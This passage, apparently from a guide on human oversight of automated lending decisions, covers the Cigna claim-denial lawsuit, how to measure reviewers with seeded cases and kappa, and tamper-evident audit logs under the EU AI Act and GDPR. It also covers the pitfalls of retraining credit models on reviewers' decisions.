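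The case is still open. Two named plaintiffs remain after a third left in August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). On 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members, Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. Both sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027 and the plaintiffs reply by 15 March. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

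### What time records can and cannot prove

Time records can show the most time a reviewer could have spent on each case. One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, according to the scorecard that ProPublica obtained. If she had worked 40 eight-hour days and done nothing else, she would have had 9.5 seconds per claim, which is too little time to read a patient's file. This estimate doesn't use the disputed 1.2-second average, but it assumes that the scorecard counted denials, as former Cigna doctors said it did.

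But the records can't show that the denials were wrong. A few seconds might be enough to confirm that two codes didn't match, but not to decide whether the patient needed the test. The dispute is therefore partly about which question the plan required the doctor to answer, and review times can't show that. In the PRAIM breast-screening study, radiologists found some cancers among examinations that typically took them only seconds to read.

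The lender can infer even less from long review times, because a reviewer may leave a file open over lunch. An average of 24 minutes could also come from ten reviews of 2 minutes and ten of 46. The lender learns more by logging which documents each reviewer opened. For example, a reviewer who cites a hospital letter as the reason for approving a loan should at least have opened it.

Speed targets can remove the checks that make review useful. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), former Cigna medical director Debby Day said her managers cared more about being fast than being right. In one case, she noticed that a nurse had entered a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Correcting the entry took time but almost certainly prevented a denial.

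### Why agreement and override rates mislead

Suppose the lender's software judges 100 payslips and gets 8 wrong. Three invented reviewers check all of them.

| Reviewer | Agrees with the software | Overrides | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 0 | 8 |
| Second | 92% | 8, all correct | 0 |
| Third | 92% | 8, all mistaken | 16 |

The first reviewer has the highest agreement rate but adds nothing. The second and third have the same override rate, although one removes every error and the other doubles the number of errors. In the bail study, override rates also didn't distinguish the better judges from the weaker ones. A very low override rate is a reason to check for rubber-stamping, but it might also mean that the software is right about nearly everything it sends for review.

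### Blind review, and review before the score

In a blind second review, another reviewer decides the same case without seeing the score or the first decision. The van Terheyden case shows why a firm might want this. Cigna's second doctor upheld the first doctor's decision, but an outsider disagreed. A single case can't show whether the first doctor's decision influenced the second.

The lender should allow for agreement by chance. If two reviewers each approve 80% of cases at random, they will agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of them. Cohen's kappa measures how far actual agreement exceeds this:

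*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two reviewers agree on 84% of cases and would agree on 68% by chance, kappa (*κ*) is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Kappa measures consistency, not accuracy, because both reviewers can make the same mistake.

To measure automation bias, the lender can take cases whose true answer it knows and hide the software's recommendation in a random half of them. Suppose reviewers judge 80% of payslips correctly without a recommendation, 90% with a correct one and 60% with a wrong one. If the software is right in a share *a* of cases, reviewers who see its recommendation judge a share 0.9*a* + 0.6(1 − *a*) correctly.

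| Software alone | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 78% |
| 75% | 80% | 82.5% |
| 92% | 80% | 87.6% |

With these invented figures, reviewers who see the software's recommendation beat both the software alone and reviewers alone only when the software is right in about 67% to 86% of cases. Above that range, the lender would do better to let the software decide, and below it, to have reviewers decide without seeing the recommendation. The same reviewers can therefore improve or worsen decisions, depending on which cases the exception rules send them. A real lender would have to measure the three rates separately for each kind of case.

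Under version 3 of its score-band rule, the lender already asks the reviewer to note a provisional view before seeing which decision the score supports, so the log shows every change of mind. PRAIM's researchers used the same order to count the alerts that changed a radiologist's decision. But someone who has just written down an opinion may defend it against good advice.

### Seeded cases with known answers

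Airports test their X-ray screeners by inserting images of weapons into pictures of real bags. A lender can test its reviewers in the same way, using copies of old applications. Staff add a known error to each copy, such as an altered payslip or another person's debts, and put it in the ordinary queue. Software must prevent any decision on these copies from reaching a customer.

Suppose a reviewer catches 35 of 50 seeded errors, or 70%. For a catch rate *p̂* in *n* cases, the Wilson interval is

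[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 56% to 81%. The test rules out a reviewer who catches nearly everything, but it can't distinguish a mediocre reviewer from a fairly good one. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take some 320 seeded files. At 24 minutes each, that is 128 hours of work, compared with 20 hours for the first 50.

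The lender also needs seeded files without errors, because a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100%. A reviewer who catches 35 of 50 errors and wrongly flags 10 of 200 clean files is finding real problems. If she flagged 140 of the clean files instead, she would be flagging 70% of both groups, which is no better than choosing files at random.

Placing the files at random times lets the lender test for fatigue. Suppose the reviewer catches 20 of 25 errors before lunch and 15 of 25 after it. With so few errors, a fall from 80% to 60% could easily arise by chance, so the lender should continue the test before changing anyone's shifts.

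Seeding makes errors more common, and people find common targets more easily, so the measured detection rate may overstate how well reviewers did before seeding began. Seeding may also keep reviewers more alert, which is a benefit as long as it continues. The rate applies only to the kinds of error that staff thought to plant, and reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes. The firm has to label seeded files in the log so that nobody later mistakes them for real applications.

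### Comparing outcomes

A lender can plant errors in files to test whether reviewers catch them. These seeded files can't show how well a reviewer predicts who will repay, so to measure that the lender has to wait and see which borrowers repay.

A lender can compare defaults among overridden cases, and among cases where the reviewer followed the score, with the defaults predicted for each group. Comparing the two groups directly is unfair to the reviewer, because applicants approved through low-side overrides have riskier scores to begin with. Suppose reviewers make 1,440 low-side overrides in a year, with an average predicted default probability of 9%, so the lender expects about 130 defaults. If only 95 occur, reviewers may have chosen the safer applicants, or the model may overestimate risk for everyone near 9%. The lender can't tell which, because it never learns whether the applicants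 its reviewers declined would have repaid.

A lender can test whether reviewers improve decisions by randomly splitting the 500 cases a month that fall in the review score band. It decides half by score, sends the rest to reviewers, and compares profit per application between the two groups. A declined application earns nothing in either group, so the lender doesn't need to know whether the applicant would have repaid. The lender couldn't run this test where the law requires a person to decide.

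This example uses the costs and reviewer error rates from the earlier comparison of approving, declining and reviewing, and assumes that scores are spread evenly over the band. The lender earns an average of $25 per application if it decides by score alone and $61 if it uses reviewers, or $46 after paying them. The gain is worthwhile, but rare and expensive defaults make the averages noisy. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the lender would need about 10,000 applications in each group. At 250 a month, this would take three and a half years, plus two more to learn the outcomes of the last loans. By then the lender would probably have changed its model and some of its reviewers, so a small lender may have to rely mostly on seeded files and blind review.

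### How the screen affects decisions

Suppose the lender's software accepts agreement with a single click but requires a written reason for each override. The lender needs to know why staff depart from the score, but the requirement also makes agreement the easier choice, particularly late in the day or when managers count completed cases. Signing in batches, which former Cigna doctors described, makes agreement easier still, because one click covers dozens of decisions.

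The lender could require a reason for every decision and ask the reviewer to name the fact in the file that settled it. This takes time, and reviewers may start pasting the same sentence into every case. The lender could also compare the two screens by assigning them at random and counting the seeded errors reviewers catch with each. With 50 errors per screen, the test would detect only a large difference, since a gap between catch rates of 70% and 60% could easily be due to chance.

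### Financial regulators' doubts

Some financial regulators now doubt that a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in individual decisions, is much of a safeguard. In May 2026, executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important for firms (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

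A law firm writing on the legal site Mondaq partly agrees. It accepts that having a person present won't by itself fix a badly designed system, but it still sees a role for staff who know when to trust the system, how to test it, and when its results no longer serve the aims of the business using it. It also warns that people feel less ownership of a decision when they are remote from it, and so may be less willing to step in. The article in The Parliament Magazine instead argues that the EU's AI Act should require tests of human oversight.

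The two positions can be combined. A senior manager who is accountable for review has a reason to care whether it works, but accountability alone won't catch an annual income entered in the monthly field. A reviewer might catch it, and the manager can measure how often by deliberately adding that error to cases sent for review. If the results are poor, the manager can move reviewers to cases where they do better than the automated score, but must keep them on decisions that the law requires a person to make.

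## How can retraining use the review log without altering it?

A lender can measure its reviewers only if its log shows what the software proposed, what the reviewer saw and what the reviewer decided. The lender will also want to use that log to retrain its model. People who prepare training data fix errors, fill gaps and add outcomes that arrived later, but an auditor needs the record as it stood on the day of the decision. The lender can meet both needs by making those changes only in copies and never editing the log.

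### What one record should contain

Suppose a freelance translator applies to the invented lender on 3 March. His only client pays him $9,000 a quarter, but he enters $9,000 as his monthly income. The score-band rule sends his application to a reviewer, who makes the same mistake when reading the bank statements and approves the loan. The audit trail, the record someone could later use to reconstruct that decision, might contain these fields.

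| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs as the model received them | Monthly income $9,000; late payments; card balance |
| Versions | Model 12; score band version 3; the version of every other active rule |
| Score, before rounding | 6.48% |
| Feature contributions | Income −0.25, late payments +0.40, card balance +0.18, in log-odds from an average applicant at −3.0 |
| Rules that fired | Score band |
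| Selection probability | 1 |
| What the reviewer saw | Screen version, documents opened, provisional view, when the score appeared |
| Times | Scored 09:12, opened 14:05, decided 14:31 |
| Disposition | Approve |
| Reason code | Income confirmed |
| Free text | "Statements show $9,000 coming in" |

The selection probability is the chance that a case with these features would go to a person. It is 1 for any case that meets an exception rule and 0.02 for each of the 9,000 applications that no rule selects, because the lender audits 2% of them at random. Each audited application therefore represents 50, and if the audits find 9 wrong decisions, the lender can estimate about 450 among the 9,000. The software has to log the probability when it routes each application, including those that aren't audited, because the lender may change the rate later. When an employee refers an application on a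 hunch, the log should record the probability as unknown.

The row on what the reviewer saw is important, though firms may be tempted to skip it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough when people and AI work together, since many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. The Cigna lawsuit supports this, since a list of the documents each doctor opened could have settled part of the dispute.

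ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on AI logging, says that a log entry can include a timestamp, a source, an event code, the data and a severity level, and it gives a user override as an example of an event. It also warns that developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. The lender should therefore give each version of the field list a number, so that a field added later doesn't look like a missing answer in an old record.

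### Why a human decision must not replace the model's output

Suppose the lender's database has a single "decision" column. The software writes "decline" for an applicant at 9%, a reviewer approves her, and the database replaces "decline" with "approve", leaving no record of the override. In the earlier example, such a database would show none of the 272 overrides reviewers made in a month.

A lender might let reviewers change the score itself, for instance from 9% to 7%, so that it meets the cut-off for approval. When the lender later compared predicted with actual defaults, it would be testing a mixture of the model's estimates and the reviewers' adjustments. If it found more defaults than predicted, it couldn't tell whether to correct the model or the reviewers.

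The model's output, the reviewer's provisional view and the disposition need separate fields, and none of them should change after the software has written it. Rerunning the model may not recover a lost score, because someone may have corrected the inputs since.

### From the event log to the training data

The design has four parts.

The first is an append-only event log, where the software can add entries but nobody can change or delete them. Receiving an application, scoring it, opening a document and approving the loan are separate events. The lender's server sets the time of each event so that employees can't backdate approvals. The ISO/IEC draft recommends keeping entries in chronological order where technically feasible.

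Second, a correction is a new event that refers to the old one. When an employee discovers that the translator earns $3,000 a month, she adds an event that gives the new figure, the evidence for it, her name and the number of the event it corrects. The original event still shows $9,000. Any screen that shows the current income can use the latest event.

A program reads the log and builds a separate label table with one row per application, including what happened to the loan. The lender can delete and rebuild this table at any time. If the lender changes its definition of default from 90 days behind to 60, it reruns the program and leaves the log unchanged. The table should keep loan outcomes and reviewers' decisions in separate columns, because a reviewer's decision may not be a valid training label.

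The fourth part is a training snapshot, a fixed and numbered copy of the rows for one training run. The training software can read the snapshot but has no permission to write to the log. If someone finds a mistake in snapshot 31, the lender creates snapshot 32. Each snapshot comes with a manifest, a short file that records:

- the cut-off date and the last log event included;
- the version of the program that built the rows, and of the definition of default;
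- the number of rows and a fingerprint of the file;
- the cases left out, such as the seeded files used to test reviewers;
- the training runs that used the snapshot, and the models they produced.

Staff can use the manifest to trace a model's lineage, the chain of records linking it to the logged events used to train it. *Record-Keeping*, aai-institute's engineering guide to the EU's AI Act, recommends similar tools, including a unique identifier for each dataset and a run identifier that lets a firm reconstruct how it produced a model.

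### Hash chains and their limits

Database permissions stop ordinary staff from editing the log, but an administrator can change permissions. A hash chain makes such editing detectable. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same fingerprint. In a chain, each fingerprint covers both the new record and the previous fingerprint:

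*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), *record*(*i*)).

*H* is the hash function, and *h*(0) is an agreed starting value. Suppose event 5,000 contains the translator's income and someone changes it from $9,000 to $3,000. The event no longer matches the stored *h*(5,000). If the person also replaces *h*(5,000), the new value is inconsistent with the stored *h*(5,001). The records need one exact format, because "9000" and "9000.0" have different hashes even though the income is the same.

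An operator who controls the whole log can still defeat the chain by changing an event and recomputing every later fingerprint. If each application produces 30 events, the lender writes 3.6 million events a year, and an ordinary computer could recompute their fingerprints in seconds or minutes. The rebuilt chain would be consistent, so checking it would not reveal the change.

The lender therefore has to give the latest fingerprint to someone the operator doesn't control. It might send the fingerprint to its outside auditor every evening, which costs almost nothing and reveals no customer details. If an operator rewrites an event from 3 March, the recomputed fingerprint for that evening will differ from the auditor's copy. The fingerprint for 2 March will still match, which shows that the earliest altered event is from 3 March. An operator can still alter an event without leaving a trace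 before the auditor receives that evening's fingerprint.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true or that staff logged everything. An approval that never reached the log leaves no broken link. To find missing entries, the lender has to compare the log with an independent source, for example by checking that every loan it paid out has a logged approval.

The VeritasChain Standards Organization promotes a logging framework that combines SHA-256 hash chains, digital signatures and fingerprints deposited externally. In a press release, it claims that current logging practices offer no cryptographic guarantee against tampering, omission or selective presentation. The techniques are well established, but the release is promotional and includes no results from a firm that uses the framework.

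### One loan with two clocks

Each fact in the log has two dates: when it was true and when the lender recorded it. Database designers call these valid time and transaction time. The translator's loan shows why training data need both. The lender pays out the loan on 4 March. The translator misses the payment due on 4 June and is in default 90 days later.

| Fact | When it was true | When the lender recorded it |
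|---|---|---|
| He states an income of $9,000 a month | 3 March | 3 March |
| The model gives 6.48% and the reviewer approves | 3 March | 3 March |
| He earns $3,000 a month | Already on 3 March | 10 March |
| He is in default | 2 September | 2 September |

The translator's income on 3 March was $3,000, but the lender believed that day that it was $9,000. The model has to be trained on the $9,000 figure, because it will also score future applicants on whatever income they type. At the correct income, his log-odds would have been 0.3 higher and his score 8.5%, above the cut-off, but no one at the lender knew that on 3 March.

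For an application scored at time *t* and a snapshot taken at time *s*, each input should be the latest value recorded by *t*, and the outcome should be the latest status recorded by *s*.

| | Snapshot of 1 April | Snapshot of 1 October |
|---|---|---|
| Income as an input | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Score | 6.48% | 6.48% |
| Correction to $3,000 | In a separate field, not as an input | In a separate field, not as an input |
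| Outcome | Unknown | Default on 2 September |

The April snapshot must not list the loan as repaid. He hasn't missed a payment, but he has had the loan for only four weeks, and the lender's definition of default covers two years. The October snapshot may include the default, but training on it can distort the default rate. Suppose the lender made 100 similar loans in March, 2 have defaulted by 1 October, and a total of 7 will default within two years. If the lender trains only on loans with known outcomes, every borrower from this group in the training data is a defaulter. If it counts the other 98 as repaid, the default rate is 2% instead of 7%. To avoid both errors, the lender can wait until all 100 loans are two years old, or use survival analysis, a family of methods that allows for loans still running.

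The other danger is leakage, in which facts from after the decision enter the training inputs. Suppose 100 borrowers each enter a quarterly income of $9,000 as a monthly one, and 20 of them default. The lender's collections staff check incomes only when a borrower stops paying, so they correct those 20 to $3,000 and leave the other 80 alone. A snapshot built from the current values would contain:

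| Income in the snapshot | Borrowers | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| $9,000 | 80 | 0 |
| $3,000 | 20 | 20 |

A model trained on these rows would learn that such borrowers are safe at $9,000 and certain to default at $3,000. It would do very well in testing if the test data came from the same table. But the next 100 applicants who make this mistake will all show $9,000, and the model will treat them as safe although about 20 will default. Restoring the inputs to their values at the time of the decision gives a snapshot with 100 borrowers at $9,000 and 20 defaults, the same pattern expected among those new applicants.

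If the lender planned to verify every applicant's income before scoring, it would be better to train on correct incomes than on ones the lender knows are wrong. But it would then need verified incomes for all 100 past borrowers, not only the 20 who defaulted.

Retraining should use the inputs as they stood when the model produced its score, which can be earlier than the final decision. For the earlier applicant who entered $30,000 in the monthly field, the log contains two scoring events, one before the reviewer's correction and one after. A model that scores applications on arrival should train on the inputs to the first event.

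### What the EU's AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. The article sets a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification, not for credit scoring. Those fields include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

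Article 12 doesn't mention an append-only log or a hash chain. A log could also comply and still be of little use to an applicant. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard written for this article, describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs whether the system was working as its provider intended. Traceability in this sense doesn't require the lender to show why its reviewer approved the translator.

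Under Article 19 of the EU AI Act, providers must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) places a similar duty on deployers. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documents that financial services law already requires. These rules apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027.

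Six months is too short for the lender, which defines default over two years. US lenders already have to keep most application records for 25 months after telling the applicant the decision. The CEN draft would also require providers to keep logs beyond the minimum period if a system could cause irreversible harm, long enough for someone to identify the harm.

Neither standard was final by mid-2026. National bodies voted on the ISO/IEC draft, 24970, between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that the ISO/IEC draft had just reached the final-draft stage and that the CEN draft, which builds on it, had gone out for comment. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists both as under development. CEN's catalogue gives publication dates in May and June 2027.

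Publication alone won't give the standards legal weight. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews a harmonised standard and then submits it for citation in the EU's Official Journal. A firm that follows the standard can be presumed to comply with the Act only after that citation. A lender can use the drafts as a checklist, but logging sold as "24970-compliant" before the citation does not provide legal protection.

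### Rules for American brokers

Securities brokers have worked under more detailed record-keeping rules for decades. In the United States, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives brokers that keep electronic records two options. They can store the records in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or they can allow changes as long as a complete audit trail shows every modification and deletion, its date and time, who made it (where applicable), and anything else needed to re-create the original.

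The SEC introduced the audit-trail option through amendments in the Federal Register (2022) and explains that a firm may use an existing system or a new one. A lender might overlook the rule's other requirements. The system must automatically verify that its storage processes are complete and accurate, and the firm needs a backup or equivalent redundancy. A senior executive or an unaffiliated third party must also promise in writing to give regulators the records if the firm fails to. A lender could reasonably want both this promise, to protect access to the records, and an auditor's copy of a fingerprint, to protect their integrity.

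The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar rule for electronic records at the companies it regulates, such as drug makers. Under eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*, the computer must generate the audit trail, and changes must not hide what was there before. The clause dates from 1997, but Buta, writing for a pharmaceutical engineering society, calls it one of the most under-implemented requirements for such systems. He says many firms simply log who changed what and when. IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), a vendor's guide, notes that the FDA uses discretion in enforcing some of the audit-trail provisions.

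Neither regime applies to the invented lender, but its correction events follow the same principle as the SEC's audit-trail option. The SEC's test also creates a problem for a firm with European customers, because deleting a record does not erase it if someone can still re-create the original.

### Erasure and purpose limitation

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their data erased in certain situations, such as when a firm no longer needs the data for its original purpose. Exceptions include data that EU or national law obliges the firm to keep and data needed for legal claims. The lender can therefore refuse to erase the translator's record while a logging law requires the lender to keep it or a dispute is possible. But an append-only log doesn't justify keeping everything forever, because a firm that builds a system that can't delete data is responsible for that limitation.

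The exceptions also don't permit a firm to train on a record. Under the GDPR's purpose limitation principle, a firm may not use data in ways incompatible with the purposes it stated when collecting them. To judge compatibility, it has to consider the link between the old and new purposes, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption. A lender can probably justify using past credit applications to improve a credit model more easily than using them for marketing, and it should tell applicants about this use from the start. If it keeps a record only to defend itself against a possible claim, it should leave that record out of new snapshots.

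Free text needs particular care because it may contain sensitive data, such as a note about the tiler's hospital treatment. A reason code such as "temporary cause, documented" would provide nearly as much information for training without mentioning her illness.

The lender can reduce the conflict by holding personal data outside the chain.

| Store | Contents | After a valid erasure request |
|---|---|---|
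| Event log | Random case number, event type, time, versions, fingerprint of the personal details | Entries stay, and the chain still matches |
| Personal store | Inputs, contributions, documents, free text, a secret random value for each entry | The lender deletes the person's entries |
| Snapshots | Copies of inputs and outcomes | The lender makes a new version without the person |

The secret random value goes into the fingerprint along with the personal details. Without it, anyone could recover an income by guessing, because there are only 25,001 whole-dollar incomes from zero to $25,000 and a computer can hash them all in well under a second. Feature contributions also belong in the personal store because incomes can be calculated from them. For example, if the weight is −0.05 per $1,000 and the baseline is $4,000, a contribution of −0.25 means the translator's income is $9,000.

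After the deletion, the auditor can still verify that nobody altered the chain, but the lender can no longer show what the model received. Before setting a deletion date, the lender should decide how long it might need that evidence. The remaining entries may also identify him if someone can match their exact times to a payment record, so they need a retention limit too.

Backups make deletion harder because an applicant's details may exist on dozens of old copies. One solution is to encrypt each applicant's details with a separate key and destroy that key when the details must be deleted. This makes the details unreadable in every copy at once, including forgotten ones.

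Lawyers disagree about whether destroying the key counts as erasure. Some argue that it does because data nobody can read can no longer affect anyone. Others object that the encrypted data still exist, a copy of the key may survive, and a future method may break the encryption. The GDPR doesn't define erasure precisely enough to settle this. The French authority CNIL said in its 2018 guidance on blockchains that such methods are not strictly erasure but can come close to its effect. A VeritasChain press release describes key destruction as compatible with the GDPR, but it is promotional and has no legal authority. The safer course is to delete the encrypted data wherever practical and rely on key destruction for backups until they expire.

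### Models trained on erased data

Removing the translator's data from a snapshot doesn't change the models already trained on it. Whether those models contain personal data depends on how they work. The lender's logistic regression consists of a few dozen weights, and one borrower among many barely affects them. If 1,200 of 20,000 borrowers in a snapshot defaulted, removing one defaulter lowers the average default rate from 6% to 5.995%. The lender's nearest-neighbor detector stores its training cases, so it still contains his case, and the lender has to remove it.

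The European Data Protection Board said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities have to judge each case. It added that if a firm developed a model with unlawfully processed data, an authority could order it to erase the dataset or even the model. This is a much greater risk for the lender than one borrower's request, which it might meet by leaving his data out of the next retraining. If an authority found that the lender had no right to train on any of its review notes, the lender could lose every model built from them.

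The manifests show which models those are. If snapshots 28 to 31 contained free text and snapshot 27 didn't, the lender can withdraw the later models and return to the one trained on snapshot 27. Without lineage, it might have to withdraw them all. Retraining from a cleaned snapshot is the surest way to remove a person's influence. Faster methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust an existing model instead, but they offer little advantage for a logistic regression that trains in minutes.

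Erasure also means the lender can't always reproduce an old training run exactly. It can keep the old manifest, note when and why it removed each row, and rerun the training on the remaining rows. If the new weights are almost the same as the old ones, that is reasonable evidence of how the lender built the original model.

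## What can a model learn from reviewers' decisions, and what misleads it?

A model can learn the wrong thing from a training snapshot even when every fact in it is correct. The lender has to choose which column the model should predict and account for how each row entered the snapshot. Reviewers' decisions are tempting to train on because they arrive within days, whereas repayment takes two years.

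### Three possible labels

A label is the answer a model learns to predict from a case's inputs. The case of the translator who entered his quarterly income in the monthly field could have any of three labels.

| Label | Question it answers | Translator's label |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | What did the reviewer decide? | Approve |
| Outcome | What happened to the loan? | Default |
| Independent expert judgement | What was the right decision on the evidence in the file? | Decline, because his correct income gives a score of 8.5% |

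A model trained on reviewers' decisions learns to imitate their mistakes too, such as the misreading of the translator's bank statements. A model trained on loan outcomes learns who repays, but only among people who received loans. An independent expert who reads the file without seeing the score or the first decision can catch the misreading, but can't predict who will lose a job.

An expert's judgement is a good label for software that checks payslips, because a person can usually determine the right answer from documents, but it is a poor substitute for data on whether the borrower defaulted when a model is meant to predict default.

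### Outcomes that earlier decisions hide

Outcomes are selective labels when earlier decisions determined which ones could be observed. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) uses an example from Kleinberg and colleagues' 2018 work on bail. A judge must release a defendant before the court can learn whether he would miss a hearing. A lender likewise learns about repayment only from applicants it approves.

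The problem is worse when the decision-maker knew something that the data omit, a complication that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also raises. Suppose reviewers approve 100 applicants who score 9%, all with a document like the tiler's hospital letter, and 5 default. A model trained without the letters would learn that applicants like these default 5% of the time. The lender might then automatically approve everyone with similar inputs, including applicants without a letter, who might default 12% of the time.

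Lakkaraju and colleagues described the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) summarises their solution as using disagreement between decision-makers who see overlapping groups of cases. The lender could try a simple version if it assigns cases to reviewers at random. Suppose the most lenient reviewer approves 280 of 400 applicants and the strictest approves 200 of 400. The lender takes the lenient reviewer's 280, removes the 80 with the riskiest scores, and compares defaults among the remaining 200 with defaults among the strict reviewer's 200. If 10 default in the first group and 16 in the second, declining applicants by score may work better than relying on the strict reviewer's decisions. The lender knows the outcome of every loan in this comparison, but learns nothing about the 120 applicants whom even the lenient reviewer declined.

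### Reviewers who have seen the score

Because of automation bias, reviewers who have seen the software's answer may partly copy it, even though their decisions are supposed to correct it. In the earlier invented payslip test, reviewers were right 80% of the time without a recommendation, 90% with a correct one and 60% with a wrong one. At those rates, if the software is right about 920 of 1,000 payslips, reviewers who see its answers would be wrong about roughly 32 of the other 80.

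| | Reviewers don't see the recommendation | Reviewers see it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 200 | 124 |
| Software's 80 mistakes that the labels repeat | 16 | 32 |

Reviewers who saw the recommendation gave more accurate labels overall, but they confirmed twice as many of the software's mistakes. The software has most to learn from those 80 payslips, so a lender that chose its labels by average accuracy would choose the wrong set.

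Automation bias can also pass on discrimination. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one. A model retrained on their decisions could therefore learn the discrimination, and human experts would appear to have approved it. As a partial remedy, the lender can use the reviewer's provisional view from the log as the label instead of the final disposition.

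### Reviewers who disagree

Random mistakes by reviewers don't cancel out when what they are looking for is rare. Suppose 5 of 1,000 payslips are fake and reviewers are wrong 5% of the time. They will probably label all 5 fakes correctly, but also label about 50 genuine payslips as fake. Only about 9% of the "fake" labels will be right, and a model trained on those labels will mostly learn what makes genuine payslips look odd.

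Consistent differences between reviewers also mislead a model. If the strictest reviewer handles all the self-employed applicants, a model trained on dispositions will learn that self-employment is a reason to decline. Assigning cases to reviewers at random prevents this.

Agreement between reviewers can also be useful to a model. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) combines outcomes with the decisions on which experts are consistent. In simulations with selective labels, this method did better than the alternatives in every setting except its known failure mode. The risk for a lender is that its reviewers agree because they share a prejudice or all misread the same form.

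### Models that change their own training data

A model's output can change what people do, and so change the outcomes used to train the next version. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* raises this concern about SPARRA, a Scottish model that estimates patients' risk of emergency hospital admission. Family doctors could already see the scores from version 3 when researchers developed version 4, and some may have acted on them.

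Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model predicts a 30% risk of admission for each of 100 patients. Doctors change the patients' treatment, and only 15 are admitted. A model retrained on that result would give similar patients a 15% risk. If doctors then treated those patients as low-risk and did nothing extra, about 30 in 100 would be admitted, so using the retrained model would cause harm even though it fit the data correctly.

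Retraining can still be worthwhile. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared a fixed model with one retrained every week. Between 2019 and 2024, the fixed model's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.799, and it increasingly underestimated risk for children with high scores. The weekly model's AUROC fell only from 0.851 to 0.838. But the researchers simulated the retraining on past records, so the retrained models' predictions could not have influenced the admissions. The result shows that retraining helps when the world changes, but it doesn't establish that retraining is safe when the model causes the change. *Cyberism Perception–Interaction Layer*, a 2026 paper on sensing systems, warns that feedback can make a system misleadingly appear to improve.

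A lending model may appear to improve with retraining while it gets worse at identifying defaulters. In *The Illusion of Improvement*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) tested repeated retraining with two machine learning methods and three real datasets. Accuracy rose while recall, the share of defaulters that the model identifies, collapsed. For example, if a lender screens out most risky applicants so that only 40 of every 1,000 borrowers default, a model that predicts repayment for everyone will be 96% accurate without identifying a single defaulter.

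Feedback can also change who applies. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls this a sampling feedback loop and notes that one group may disappear from the pool altogether. If seasonal workers stop applying because they hear that the lender always declines them, later snapshots won't contain the evidence that the lender was wrong.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

The exception rules also create a selection problem, but the lender can correct it because it knows each application's probability of being reviewed. Suppose that in one month reviewers examine the 1,000 cases the rules selected and find that the system's proposed action was wrong in 150. They also examine a random 180 (2%) of the other 9,000 applications and find 4 errors.

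Pooling the two groups gives 154 errors in 1,180 cases, or 13.1%. This greatly overstates the system's error rate, since the rules deliberately selected doubtful cases. Inverse-probability weighting divides each error by the probability that a person would examine that case:

estimated errors = Σ *eᵢ*/*πᵢ*.

Here *eᵢ* is 1 if case *i* was an error and 0 otherwise, and *πᵢ* is its selection probability. As before, each audited case represents 50. The estimated error rate is

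(150 + 4/0.02) / 10,000 = 350 / 10,000 = 3.5%.

More than half of the estimated errors are therefore in applications that no rule selected, although the audits found only four of them.

Four errors are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. For the 9,000, the Wilson interval used earlier for seeded files is about 0.9% to 5.6%, or 78 to 502 errors, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 2.3% to 6.5%. A year of audits at the same rate would find about 48 errors in 2,160 cases and narrow the overall range to between 3.0% and 4.1%, but only if the error rate had stayed the same all year.

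Weighting also magnifies reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly flag 1% of correct cases, about two of the four errors are false alarms, and the estimate should be closer to 2.5%. A second person should check every error that an audit finds, which takes little time when there are only four.

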